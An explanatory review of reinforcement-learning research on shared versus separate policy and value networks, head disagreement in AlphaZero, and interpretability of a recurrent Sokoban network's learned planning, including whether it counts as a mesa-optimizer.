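In the smaller version of the network, the trunk has 39 layers and about 98% of the weights. The policy head adds two layers and the value head three. Changing a weight in one head affects only that head's output, but changing a weight in the trunk usually affects both, so gradient descent adds the two corrections. If the value correction would raise a trunk weight by 3 units and the move-prediction correction would lower it by 2, the weight rises by 1, and move prediction gets slightly worse. Researchers call this interference. When both corrections are in the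 same direction, training each head helps to train features that the other can use.

The heads also use only a small part of what the trunk produces. At each point on the board, the trunk's last layer has 256 activations, which the policy head first reduces to two numbers and the value head to one. The value head therefore uses one direction in this 256-dimensional space, and the policy head uses two. Those directions could be perpendicular even if both heads relied on every earlier layer, so the angles between them would reveal little about how the trunk works.

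### Joint and separate networks in Go

To test whether joining AlphaGo's separate policy and value networks helped, Silver and colleagues trained four designs on the same 2 million self-play games. The policy and value heads shared a single trunk in two designs and had a full trunk each in the other two. The researchers then measured how well each design predicted human professionals' moves and game results, and how strongly it played when combined with a tree search.

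The joint networks were slightly worse at predicting moves, but they had a lower value error and were about 600 Elo points stronger. On the usual Elo scale, that advantage corresponds to an expected score of about 97%.

Part of the gain came from speed. Every program had five seconds per move, and a program with one trunk can examine more positions in that time than one with two. Silver and colleagues thought it mattered more that training on both errors pushes the trunk towards features with several uses, which makes it less likely to fit quirks of the training data. The two effects can't be separated using the tournament results, because the programs had equal time rather than an equal number of simulations.

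The small loss in move prediction is weak evidence that sharing harmed the policy. A self-taught network predicted only 49.0% of professionals' moves, compared with 54.3% for a network with the same architecture trained on human games, yet the self-taught program played much better.

How Silver and colleagues weighted the two errors depended on the data. When they trained on human games, they multiplied the value error by 0.01 to avoid overfitting. A game supplies many positions but only one result, so a network can reduce its value error by recognising the game instead of judging the position. With millions of self-play games, they could weight the errors equally.

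### Interference in video games

Many agents that learn from images also use a shared trunk for the policy, called the actor, and the value function, called the critic. A common test is Procgen, a set of 16 video games with automatically generated levels. An agent can train on 200 levels and then be tested on levels it has never seen. The usual baseline is PPO (proximal policy optimization), which changes the actor in small steps and uses the critic to judge whether an action turned out better than expected.

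*Phasic Policy Gradient* (Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues, 2020) argued that sharing a trunk causes interference and forces the actor and critic to train on the same data equally often. In its experiments, one pass over each batch of data was nearly always enough for the actor, while the critic benefited from many more. The paper's method, PPG, gives the critic its own network and adds a second value head to the actor's network. The value error changes the actor's trunk only after every 32 rounds, when the trunk is also trained to predict values and a penalty keeps the actor's action probabilities close to what they were. PPG learned faster than PPO in nearly every game.

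This is not evidence for complete separation. When Cobbe and colleagues gave PPO two unconnected networks, it did much worse than with one. A single-trunk version of PPG, which let the value error change the trunk only during the special phases, did almost as well as the two-trunk version. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from controlling when the value error can change the shared features. *PPG Reloaded* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) later argued that data diversity and the penalty on policy changes matter, rather than extra critic training or long gaps between the special phases.

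*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) identifies a different problem with sharing. In the Procgen game Ninja, an agent earns 10 points for reaching a goal that is always to its right. Two levels can open with essentially the same scene, one on a black background and the other on a blue one. The best action in both is to move right, but a typical agent needs 24 steps to finish the first level and 50 to finish the second. If each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 0.1%, the first opening is worth 9.76 points and the second 9.51.

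The agent cannot see how long a level is, so to predict these values it has to recognise the level, perhaps from its background colour. If the actor shares the critic's trunk, it may rely on the same colours and fail on new levels.

Raileanu and Fergus also used two networks, but they trained the actor's network to predict the advantage of each action, which is how much better that action is than the policy's average choice:

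$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and $V(s)$ is the value of the state itself. The advantage should depend less on the length of the level, because a long level lowers both terms. Predicting it gave the actor's trunk a useful training signal, and so avoided the failure of PPO with two unconnected networks. On four games, this method (DAAC) beat a version whose actor predicted values instead, and a version with a single network that predicted both.

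Some of Raileanu and Fergus's other evidence is less convincing. They found that agents trained on more levels had larger value errors and did better on new levels, and took this as support for their explanation. But adding levels makes memorization harder and gives the actor more varied experience, so we would expect the same correlation even if sharing a trunk did no harm.

Moon, Lee and Song (2022) returned to a single trunk in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* and trained the critic less often but on more data. Between critic updates, a penalty keeps the critic's outputs steady while the actor learns. The table gives average scores on new levels, scaled so that PPO scores 100.

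| Method | What trains the actor's trunk | Raileanu and Fergus | Moon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Actions and values together | 100 | 100 |
| PPG | Actions, with values at intervals | 152 | 160 |
| DAAC | Actions and advantages | 162 | 137 |
| Delayed critic | Actions, with values at intervals, in one shared network | Not tested | 185 |

The two studies rank PPG and DAAC differently, probably in part because Raileanu and Fergus tuned DAAC's settings for each game, while Moon and colleagues used one setting for all games. The delayed critic's lead is also uncertain. When another group reimplemented these methods, PPG did about 10% better than the original and the delayed critic about 10% worse, which would be enough to reverse their order. These scores therefore do not show that shared or separate networks are generally better. Engineers still use both designs. *Reinforcement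 learning to choose optimizers* (2026) describes a shared representation as typical, but uses DAAC's separate networks because its agent must handle new problems.

Differences between the games may explain much of the contrast with Go. A Go program sees the whole board, and the features that predict the winner, such as which groups of stones are safe, also help it choose a move. In Ninja, some of what predicts the value is irrelevant to the best action. The AlphaGo Zero comparison also used 2 million games, while the Procgen agents had 200 levels.

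### What the actor and critic learn when they are apart

The group that reimplemented PPG and the delayed critic also measured what changes inside the networks. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, used mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

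If a trunk's activations revealed exactly which of 200 equally common levels the agent was playing, the information would be $\log 200$, or about 5.3 nats.

Let $Z$ be the trunk's output at one step and $Z'$ its output at the next. Garcin and colleagues trained PPO on Procgen with shared and with separate trunks, then calculated how much separating the trunks changed each kind of information.

| Measure | What the activations reveal | Actor | Critic |
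|---|---|---|---|
| $I(Z;L)$ | Which training level this is | −20% | +35% |
| $I(Z;V)$ | How much reward is still to come | +37% | +41% |
| $I((Z,Z');A)$ | Which action led from one state to the next | +23% | −48% |
| $I(Z;Z')$ | Whether two states are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The actor became better at representing actions and less tied to particular levels, while the critic changed in the opposite way. The same broad pattern appeared with PPG and with the delayed critic. The exact percentages may be inaccurate because the method estimates information from distances between nearby points. With high-dimensional images, it sometimes estimates that a trunk's output contains more information than the image that produced it, which is impossible.

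Information about the level matters because it limits how badly an agent can generalize. If $|L|$ is the number of training levels and all values lie between $-D/2$ and $D/2$, then

$$\text{score on training levels} - \text{score on all levels} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\,I(Z_A;L)},$$

where $Z_A$ is the output of the actor's trunk. With 200 levels, values between −5 and 5 and 1 unit of information, the gap can be at most 1 point. Cutting the information by 20% lowers the limit to about 0.89. This is only an upper bound, so the actual gap may be much smaller.

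Garcin and colleagues also found that PPO with separate trunks outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters. This seems to contradict Cobbe and colleagues' experiment, in which separate networks failed. The training schedule may be one reason for the difference. Garcin and colleagues trained the separate actor for one pass over each batch and the separate critic for nine, but trained the shared network for three. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the extra critic training that separation makes possible.

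The actor's 37% gain in information about value is the most surprising result in the table, because nothing trained the separate actor to predict values. The gain arose because the images the agent saw contained more information about value. The actor's trunk kept about 90% of what was available in them, compared with 89% for the shared trunk. The critic's estimates determine which actions training reinforces, so they influence where the agent goes and what it sees next. The two networks can therefore affect each other even though they share no weights. Garcin and colleagues conclude that the critic steers the agent towards data that suits the critic's own training.

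They also offer an explanation for why training the actor on values sometimes helps and sometimes hurts. Part of what a trunk knows about value applies within any level, and part comes from recognising the level:

$$I(Z;V) = I(Z;V\mid L) + \big[I(Z;L) - I(Z;L\mid V)\big].$$

The bracketed part encourages overfitting. In PPG, value training improved the actor only when it used large, varied batches of data, which presumably favoured the part that applies everywhere.

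### Can one trunk be optimal for both?

Garcin and colleagues argue that one representation generally cannot be optimal for both the actor and the critic. They illustrate this with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The agent accepts or rejects each part and receives a higher reward for a correct decision than for a mistake. The episode ends after the last part, or earlier if the agent accepts a defective one.

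An ideal actor needs only two internal states, "accept" and "reject". If defects occur at random, the current state doesn't help predict the next one, so $I(Z;Z')$ is 0. This is consistent with the 96% drop in Procgen.

An ideal critic must track how many parts are left. Suppose each correct decision earns 1 point and the agent never makes a mistake. The value is then 3 with three parts left, 2 with two, and 1 with one, whether or not the current part is defective. The critic's internal states follow one another predictably, but they do not distinguish a good part from a bad one. An actor that received only these states could do no better than reject everything, which prevents the episode from ending early.

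The argument depends on a strict definition of "optimal", which requires a representation to allow the lowest possible error with as few distinct states as possible. With up to three parts left, the actor needs two states and the critic needs three. A trunk with six states, one for each combination, would let both heads perform perfectly, and it is not optimal under this definition only because it has more states than either head needs.

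The example does not rule out a good shared trunk, because one direction in the trunk's activations could carry "accept or reject" and a perpendicular direction could carry the number of parts left, with each head reading its own direction. Sharing becomes a problem when the trunk is too small to hold both, or when the actor starts to use the critic's direction and so learns behavior that works only on the training levels. We can't tell from the Procgen percentages whether a shared trunk has such directions, because they compare total amounts of information rather than where it is in the trunk.

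### Why the actor is not the planner

In Procgen, the critic's information about which states follow each other more than quadrupled, while the actor's almost disappeared. The critic needs this information because the value of a state depends on the states that come after it. If the critic were purely an evaluator and the actor a planner, we might expect the actor to hold this information instead.

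The separate critic is not the planner either, because a planner has to predict how the results of different actions would differ, and the critic contained less information about actions than the shared trunk did. Much of its information about the future could be quite simple. For example, if a trunk represents the background colour and the number of steps left, it is easy to match "black, 24 steps" with "black, 23 steps" without any information about what the buttons do.

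Garcin and colleagues proved that if a trunk keeps all the available information about actions and about consecutive states, its activations form a self-contained model of the environment, in which the next internal state depends only on the present one and the action. Using separate trunks moved the actor and the critic away from this condition in opposite directions, and agents that kept more of the combined information did not perform significantly better. PPO apparently doesn't need a trunk that could support planning with such a model.

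The policy head already contains judgements about what is good, because evaluation shapes it during training. PPO makes an action more likely when it turns out better than the critic predicted. AlphaGo Zero's policy head learns from a search guided by the value head. A policy head that gives one move 80% and another 20% is scoring the two moves, even if the network has not compared any future positions.

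This would matter to an engineer who replaced only the value head. AlphaGo Zero's search chooses the move with the highest sum of its average value so far, $Q(s,a)$, and a bonus:

$$U(s,a) = c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

$P(s,a)$ is the policy head's probability for the move, $N(s,a)$ is the number of visits so far, and $c_{\text{puct}}$ sets how much the search explores. Suppose the old policy head gives move A 95% and move B 5%. The new value head rates A at 0 and would rate B much higher. Because unvisited moves also start at 0, the search visits A 18 times before B's total equals A's. If the policy head had given the moves equal probabilities, B would have got the second visit.

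With 1,600 simulations per move, as in AlphaGo Zero's self-play, the delay at this one position hardly matters. With 20, the search would use most of them on the move the old goal favoured. The same delay can occur at every position deeper in the tree. The old policy head therefore slows the search much as an outdated heuristic does in Shah's objection.

### When the two heads disagree

AlphaGo Zero's training loss scores the accuracy of moves and values separately, and no term requires the two to be consistent. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) found that AlphaZero's policy and value outputs often contradict each other. In some tic-tac-toe positions, for example, the policy picks a winning move while the value head predicts that the player will lose.

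To measure this, they turned the values into a second policy. The value head scores the position $s'_a$ that each move would lead to, and moves with higher scores get higher probabilities:

$$\pi_v(a\mid s) = \frac{e^{v(s'_a)}}{\sum_b e^{v(s'_b)}}.$$

They then calculated the KL divergence between AlphaZero's usual policy, $\pi_p$, and this one:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_p\,\|\,\pi_v) = \sum_a \pi_p(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi_p(a\mid s)}{\pi_v(a\mid s)}.$$

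The divergence is 0 when the two policies are identical. Suppose the usual policy gives move A 90% and move B 10%. If the values after A and B are 0.5 and −0.5, the second policy gives A 73%, and the divergence is 0.09. If the values are swapped, the divergence is 0.89.

The measure has two weaknesses. Grupen and colleagues define $\pi_p$ by the search's visit counts, not the policy head's output. Those counts already depend on the value head, so the measure may understate how much the two heads' raw outputs differ. It can also be large when nothing is wrong. Suppose one of five moves wins and the other four lose, the value head rates all five perfectly, and the search puts all its probability on the winning move. The second policy still gives that move only 65%, so the divergence is 0.43. Training could lower this number just by making the usual policy less decisive.

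Grupen and colleagues tested AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe, four-by-four tic-tac-toe, and Connect Four. These games have been solved, so they could compare the value head's estimates with the correct values. In tic-tac-toe, they could check every legal position. AlphaZero played perfectly, but its value head made large errors in positions that had rarely or never come up in training. These errors didn't show in its play because the search avoided those positions.

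A version that started its training games from random positions had far more accurate values, but its divergence was even higher than the standard version's. Grupen and colleagues conclude that accurate values do not guarantee consistent heads. The measure may also partly explain the result, since accurate values and a confident policy can produce a high divergence by themselves.

Their remedy, VISA-VIS, changes training in two ways. During self-play, the program sometimes chooses its move from $\pi_v$ instead of from the search, so errors in the values affect the games it learns from. Training also adds a rotated, reflected or colour-swapped version of each position, choosing the one whose value estimate differs most from the original's. In tic-tac-toe, VISA-VIS cut the divergence by about half. The average value error on poorly covered positions fell from 1.44 to 0.64, on a scale where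 predicting a certain loss in a won position counts as 4.

Grupen and colleagues searched for difficult positions in the larger games by making AlphaZero play the move to which it assigned the lowest probability. They collected late positions where its value error was above 1, which gave 10,241 positions in four-by-four tic-tac-toe and 52,768 in Connect Four.

| Game | Training | Average value error | KL divergence |
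|---|---|---|---|
| Four-by-four tic-tac-toe | AlphaZero | 2.63 | 1.41 |
| Four-by-four tic-tac-toe | VISA-VIS | 1.20 | 0.327 |
| Connect Four | AlphaZero | 2.36 | 0.975 |
| Connect Four | VISA-VIS | 1.29 | 0.425 |

These averages are weak evidence about ordinary positions, because the researchers selected positions that AlphaZero judged badly. This selection also favours any method compared with AlphaZero. But three separately trained AlphaZero networks misjudged the same positions in the four-by-four game, so the errors were not accidents of a single training run.

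Other researchers have found chess positions where a network's two heads favour different moves. Such disagreements make it unlikely that both heads rely on one internal score, but they do not imply that the trunk contains two separate evaluators. For instance, a single feature might detect a line that the player can complete, and the policy head might give it a large weight while the value head gives it almost none. The heads would then disagree even though they shared every layer of the trunk.

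## What is inside a network that learned to plan in Sokoban?

A network's policy and value heads don't show whether the trunk beneath them plans. Researchers have looked inside the trunk of one small network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban and traced much of its planning to particular weights. The network builds routes, discards those that run into walls and chooses between the rest. It uses the same activations for all three, so its plans are hard to separate from its evaluation of them.

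### A network with no built-in planner

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a single move can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these experiments have a playable area of 8 by 8 squares, with four boxes and four targets.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a recurrent network on 900,000 such levels. The network was given no model of the rules and, unlike MCTSnets, no search tree to fill in. Its trunk has three recurrent layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square of the grid. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times. Each pass is called a tick. The network keeps its activations from one move to the next. The trunk's output feeds the policy and value heads.

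The network solved 99% of new levels, while an agent with a built-in procedure for imagining future moves solved 84%. Making the trained network wait a few steps at the start of a level raised its success rate on harder levels by about 5%. Its input did not change during those steps, so the gain had to come from further computation. However, Guez and colleagues measured planning only by behaviour, and a network could use the extra time for something other than comparing routes.

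### Plans that researchers can read and change

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes on a network of this kind. A probe used the 32 numbers that one layer keeps for a square to predict which way the agent would next push a box off that square, if at all. The predictions, drawn as arrows on the grid, usually formed paths from boxes to targets. They became more accurate over 15 extra ticks of thinking time.

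To test whether the network used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They edited the activations to mark the short route as unused and to point the agent towards the first square of the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent then walked the long way in 90% to 99% of attempts. Similar edits made it push a box the long way in 56% to 81% of attempts. Random edits of about the same size succeeded only 4% to 34% of the time.

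Du and Chung (2026) provide some further support in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* They gave a group of AI agents the trained network and the research question, but not the original paper on the network. On average, the agents rediscovered 75.8% of that paper's main findings. The paper may have been in the training data of the agents' language models, though other research systems built on similar models recovered less than 20%.

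In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the network and could predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. They noticed that the agent sometimes walked in circles early in a level, even though it lost 0.1 points of reward with every step. When they gave it six steps of thinking time first, about three quarters of these early circles disappeared. The agent had apparently learned to stall while its plan improved.

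The evidence for evaluation was much weaker. Bush and colleagues counted an agent as planning only if it evaluates its plans, but their evidence that the network does this came from examples in which it dropped a blocked route and formed another. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to find the value of each plan, but the probe failed to find it. In 2024 they concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value.

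### Path channels and the weights between them

A year later, some of the same researchers examined the network's weights and reached a different conclusion. In *Interpreting learned search*, which later appeared as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) went through the network channel by channel. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for each square, and a channel is a map of one of those numbers across the grid. The three layers together have 96 channels.

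They found that 59 of these, the path channels, hold the plan. Twenty represent box movements, ten represent the agent's own movements, and 29 combine several directions. If a box-down channel is highly active at a square, the agent will push a box down from that square when a box gets there. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. This lets the network plan to push one box to the right from a square and later push another box down from the same square.

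The layers are convolutional, so the network applies the same small grids of weights, called kernels, at every square. Leaving out the gates that control each layer's memory, the input to channel $k$ at square $(x,y)$ is

$$z_k(x,y)=\sum_j\ \sum_{\Delta x,\Delta y\in\{-1,0,1\}}K_{jk}(\Delta x,\Delta y)\;h_j(x+\Delta x,\,y+\Delta y),$$

where $h_j$ is the activation of channel $j$ and $K_{jk}$ is the 3-by-3 kernel from channel $j$ to channel $k$. A square can therefore receive information only from itself and its eight neighbours at each application. A simplified version of the important weights looks like this:

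| Active channel and square | Channel it affects | Weight | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down, one square above | Down | Large, positive | Extends a path forwards |
| Down, one square below | Down | Large, positive | Extends a path backwards |
| Down, one square above | Right | Smaller, positive | Adds a turn |
| Right, same square | Down | Negative | Makes the directions compete |

The first two kinds of weight act as part of a model of the game, because they encode where a box ends up after a push. The network starts paths at the boxes, the targets and the agent, then extends them until they reach a target or an obstacle. Other weights copy the planned pushes into the agent's channels, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand behind a box to push it. A few final channels extract the next move for the policy head.

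### Two routes on a small grid

Suppose a box stands on square a1 and its target is c3, in a room with enough open floor for the agent to get behind the box:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Box | | |
| **2** | | | |
| **3** | | | Target |

The box can go down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes take four pushes. If we ignore routes through the middle square, the plan develops as follows:

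| Stage | Squares active in the down channel | Squares active in the right channel |
|---|---|---|
| Paths start at the box and the target | a1, c2 | a1, b3 |
| Paths extend from both ends | a1, a2, c1, c2 | a1, b1, a3, b3 |
| One route wins | a1, a2 | a3, b3 |

At the second stage, the network has two complete routes. Pushing down from a2 takes the box to a3, where the right channel is already active, and pushing right from b1 takes the box to c1, where the down channel is active. The two routes conflict only at a1, where both the down and right channels are active.

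The competing weights resolve this conflict. For example, suppose each direction at a1 starts with an activation of 0.6. At every update, down becomes 1.5 times its old value minus half of right, and right becomes 1.4 times its old value minus half of down, with both kept between 0 and 1. After three updates, down is at 0.72 and right at 0.32. After five, down is at 1 and right at 0, so a small bias toward down is enough to select it, and the route that starts to the right fades.

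Taufeeque and colleagues call this mechanism winner-takes-all and tested it on a real level with two equally good routes. Both routes appeared during the first step. During the second, the down route won because the network's weights slightly favour it. When the researchers set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

Adding a wall on b3 produces a negative activation in the right channel, and the same weights that extend paths carry it back through a3 and a2 towards the box. If this lowers down's starting activation at a1 from 0.6 to 0.4, right wins within three updates, despite the bias towards down.

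The researchers watched this happen on a larger level. A path growing backwards from a target went straight at a junction, because the weights for extending a path straight are stronger than those for turning it, and later hit a wall. Negative activation spread back along the path until the other branch at the junction could grow, and that branch led to the solution. When the researchers forced the activations near the wall to be positive, the network's plan went straight through the wall.

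They repeated this test on moments from 512 levels when part of a plan had suddenly faded next to a negative square. Making the negative square positive prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels and 48.9% for the short-term ones. They attribute the lower rate partly to competition between directions, which also produces negative activations in the short-term channels.

### Ablations, edits and other training runs

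To find out which channels store the plan between moves, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the stored activations of one group of channels at a time. They substituted the activations the network would have computed from the previous picture alone, starting with an empty memory. The affected channels could still do short calculations but couldn't build on earlier ones.

Doing this to all 59 path channels lowered the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Because the first group is larger, they also tried 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the solve rate fell by 41.3%. The path channels therefore matter far more for long-term planning, though the 10.5% drop suggests that the others store something useful too.

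They also edited channels at 10,000 moments of play to see whether this could change the agent's next action. The table compares the results with those of edits based on the 2024 probes.

| What they edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels that pass the next action to the policy head | 99.7% |
| Channels that extract the next action on the grid | 98.9% |
| Box and agent path channels together | 88.1% |
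| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
| Directions found by the box probe | 82.5% |
| Directions found by the agent probe | 20.7% |

These figures use a generous standard, counting an edit as a success if it can produce any of the alternative actions. The box probe's success rate in 2024 was only 49.3% when averaged across the alternatives. The agent channels probably score lower because they affect the next move only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was pushing one.

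Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar path channels and extension kernels. Most also had clear winner-takes-all weights. An automatic method labelled the channels in these networks, which is less reliable than inspecting them by hand. Still, the similarities make it unlikely that the mechanism was an accident of one training run.

None of these experiments damages search while sparing evaluation, or the reverse. They show that the path channels matter, but a channel that stored both a plan and its score would give the same results as one that stored only a plan.

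### One representation for plan and value

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the path channels store both, and compare the activations to a Q function, or set of action values. The path channels hold a number for every square and direction. Targets raise nearby numbers and obstacles lower them. The extension kernels spread both effects along paths, and the network usually picks the direction with the highest number.

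The same activation also encodes where the box will go. We can read the route from which channels are active, and use how active they are to predict which route will survive. Material and king safety had separate directions in the two-neuron layer, but nobody has found separate directions for plan and value here. Increasing the down channel's activation at a square raises the rating of the move down and also adds that move to the plan.

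This may explain why the 2024 search for plan values failed. A linear probe has a good chance of finding a score that the network stores separately for each plan, but is less likely to find one that exists only as the relative strength of many local activations. A failed probe is still weak evidence either way.

The weights separate more cleanly than the activations. Extension depends on weights between neighbouring squares, while competition depends on weights between directions at the same square. Setting the kernels between down and right to zero stopped the network from choosing a route, but both routes remained, which resembles a one-way dissociation. This change may also have removed some of the network's ability to plan turns, since turning also uses kernels between different directions.

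Even a perfectly clean cut of this kind would not isolate the evaluation. It would remove the choice between routes, but negative activations would still spread back from walls and erase bad routes. The extension kernels that spread these activations also build the routes, so an engineer who wanted to change how the network evaluates a blocked path would have to change how it constructs paths.

Experiments on larger grids show that the strength of activations affects both how far the network can search and whether it can reject bad routes. The network's plans fade as they get longer, and beyond 10 to 15 squares they often fail to connect. If each extension kept 90% of the previous strength, for example, 21% would remain after 15 squares and 1.5% after 40. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels that maintain the plan by 1.2, which let the network solve some levels that had been too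 large for it. When they multiplied the kernels by 1.4 on a 40-by-40 level, the plan got stuck in a loop and could not backtrack.

### A preference for short routes with no score for length

The agent loses 0.1 points at every step and, as we would expect, usually takes the shorter of two routes. A conventional planner might penalise long routes through a term in its scoring function, such as the distance term in A*. The path channels seem to have no such term.

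Short routes win because they connect sooner. If a path grows by one square per update from both the box and the target, the two ends of a 7-square route meet after four updates, and the ends of a 13-square route meet after seven. By the seventh update, the shorter route has usually become strong enough to suppress the longer one.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this explanation on a level with routes of 7 and 13 squares. They wrote both routes into the network's starting activations, leaving out two squares of each. Both routes then connected to the target, and the network chose the longer one because straight extension activated its last squares more strongly. When they left out three squares of the longer route and two of the shorter, the network chose the shorter one.

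A value function that tracked the training reward should have rated the shorter route higher in both cases, since six extra pushes reduce the reward by 0.6 points. The researchers conclude that the network favours whichever valid route is closest to completion. The test used a single specially built level, and the network would not normally begin with two nearly finished routes. But the result is hard to explain if the network stores route length as a score and uses that score to choose between routes.

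On large grids, the fading of long plans could also put long routes at a disadvantage, so activation strength may depend partly on route length there. It still would not measure how much reward a route loses, because the researchers could change how quickly plans fade without changing any rewards.

Standard search algorithms can have this kind of preference too. Breadth-first search, for example, explores every place one step away, then every place two steps away, and so on. The first route it finds to the destination is the shortest, even though it never scores a route. To make it prefer scenic routes, a programmer would have to change the order in which it explores, because it has no scoring function to edit. Similarly, to make the Sokoban agent's choice of plan depend less on length, an engineer would have to change how its plans grow.

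The network's value head explicitly estimates future reward. Taufeeque and colleagues think this head probably counts the active squares in the path channels. That would make sense, because a plan with 30 moves left will lose about 3 points to step penalties. Shannon's program scores positions to choose a line of play, but this head would calculate its score from a plan the trunk had already formed.

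If they are right, the network has an estimate that reflects length but chooses the route without that estimate, using other numbers in the path channels. The value head helps to train the network, but the trained agent takes its moves from the policy head, so deleting the value head after training would leave every move unchanged. The value head is easy to separate from the search because the search uses a different evaluation.

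### Is the network a mesa-optimizer?

*Pacing Outside the Box*, a post from the research organisation FAR.AI, called the Sokoban network a mesa-optimizer, or learned optimizer, before anyone had worked out the mechanism. Once it was known, Taufeeque and colleagues said that they had settled whether such agents exist, citing the network's planning process and its learned value function. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues are a little more cautious in a conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, where they describe "sort of a value function" but still call the network a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer.

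There is strong evidence that the network learned to search. It holds several partial routes at once, extends them using knowledge of how boxes move, abandons some and selects among the others. When researchers interfere with any of these steps, the network fails in roughly the way they predicted. This evidence goes well beyond that of 2024, when the same group had found neither simultaneous plans nor a way of choosing between them.

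The case for a value function is weaker. An activation reflects whether a path leads to a target or a wall, but the network's choice among routes that work depends on which one connects first, how straight it is and which direction the weights happen to favour. Slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, or moving the agent by one square, sometimes changes the chosen plan for no apparent reason. These influences affect which route the network chooses without making that route better as measured by the reward.

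The network seems to test whether each route works and then run a race between those that do. Its objective, as far as we can identify one, is to connect boxes to targets by unobstructed paths. The training reward also penalises each step, and the race usually compensates for the lack of this penalty in the objective by favouring shorter routes.

The network could still qualify as a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues require the objective to be explicitly represented, but they don't require it to be separate from the search, and the network represents the targets explicitly in their own channels. Whether its path activations represent the rest of the objective explicitly enough depends partly on how strictly we read the definition. An earlier FAR.AI project met a similar difficulty. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a maze network as "technically a learned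 optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but says its range of goals is too narrow to tell us much about more capable systems.

### How far do the findings extend?

The Sokoban network's method partly works outside its training conditions. Guez and colleagues found that performance dropped by only 3.5% on levels with seven boxes instead of four. The network's heads accept only one grid size, so it must be changed to run on larger grids. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the heads with a small probe that reads the next action from the trunk. The modified network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than its training levels in both dimensions, and 221 of 486 that were no larger.

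The network's failures match the mechanism. Its trunk had the right procedure, but its plans faded too soon. On zig-zag levels, which need a long plan but involve no difficult choices, the network succeeded on grids up to 15 by 15 and failed on larger ones, however much thinking time it had. Multiplying the kernels by 1.2 extended its range to 25 by 25.

Even this network is not fully explained. Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of its 96 channels, and they don't know how it decides when to switch from one box to another. Such decisions could involve an evaluation of the whole level that the path channels do not contain.

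The network is also small and unusually well matched to its task. It has about 1.3 million parameters, roughly a hundredth as many as GPT-2 small, an early language model. Its layers keep separate activations for each square, which provide an obvious place to store a move from that square, and its small kernels suit a game in which boxes move one square at a time. The link between route length and speed also depends on this design, because each application of a kernel can spread a plan only a short distance. A transformer can pass information between distant positions in one layer, so it might have to account for route length in some other way.

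Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a non-recurrent network that plays Sokoban and a recurrent one that plays a simplified version of Pac-Man. But finding a plan in a network's activations does not reveal how the network chose it, and researchers have traced the competition between routes only in the recurrent Sokoban networks.

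## Can a network find the better action and still not choose it?

The Sokoban network is hard to divide into search and evaluation because the same activations carry its plans and the strengths that determine which plan it follows. Researchers have found cases that look more separable in a chess network and several language models, where the activations contain information about the better action but the network chooses a worse one. How much these cases tell us about whether search and evaluation are separate depends on whether the network was using that information, and for what.

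### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero normally plays with a tree search, but its policy network is strong without one. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone to find out whether it considers future moves in a single forward pass. The network is a 15-layer transformer that keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. A move's score depends only on the final activations of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about a future move in the activations of that move's two squares.

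The researchers looked for signs that Leela considers future moves, using puzzles with a single winning move. In one, White puts a knight on g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. They kept about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a smaller version did not, because look-ahead is most likely to matter in those puzzles. They do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position.

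Their main method was activation patching. They ran Leela on a puzzle and on a slightly altered position, then copied the activations for one square in one layer from the second run into the first. They chose alterations that changed Leela's preferred move but barely affected the weaker network, so that simple heuristics would mostly not detect the difference. They measured how far the patch lowered the log odds of the winning move, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the move's probability.

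In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares with no special role averaged only 0.55. The rook has not reached h4 when the network chooses the knight move, so the choice depends on something the network has stored about a later move.

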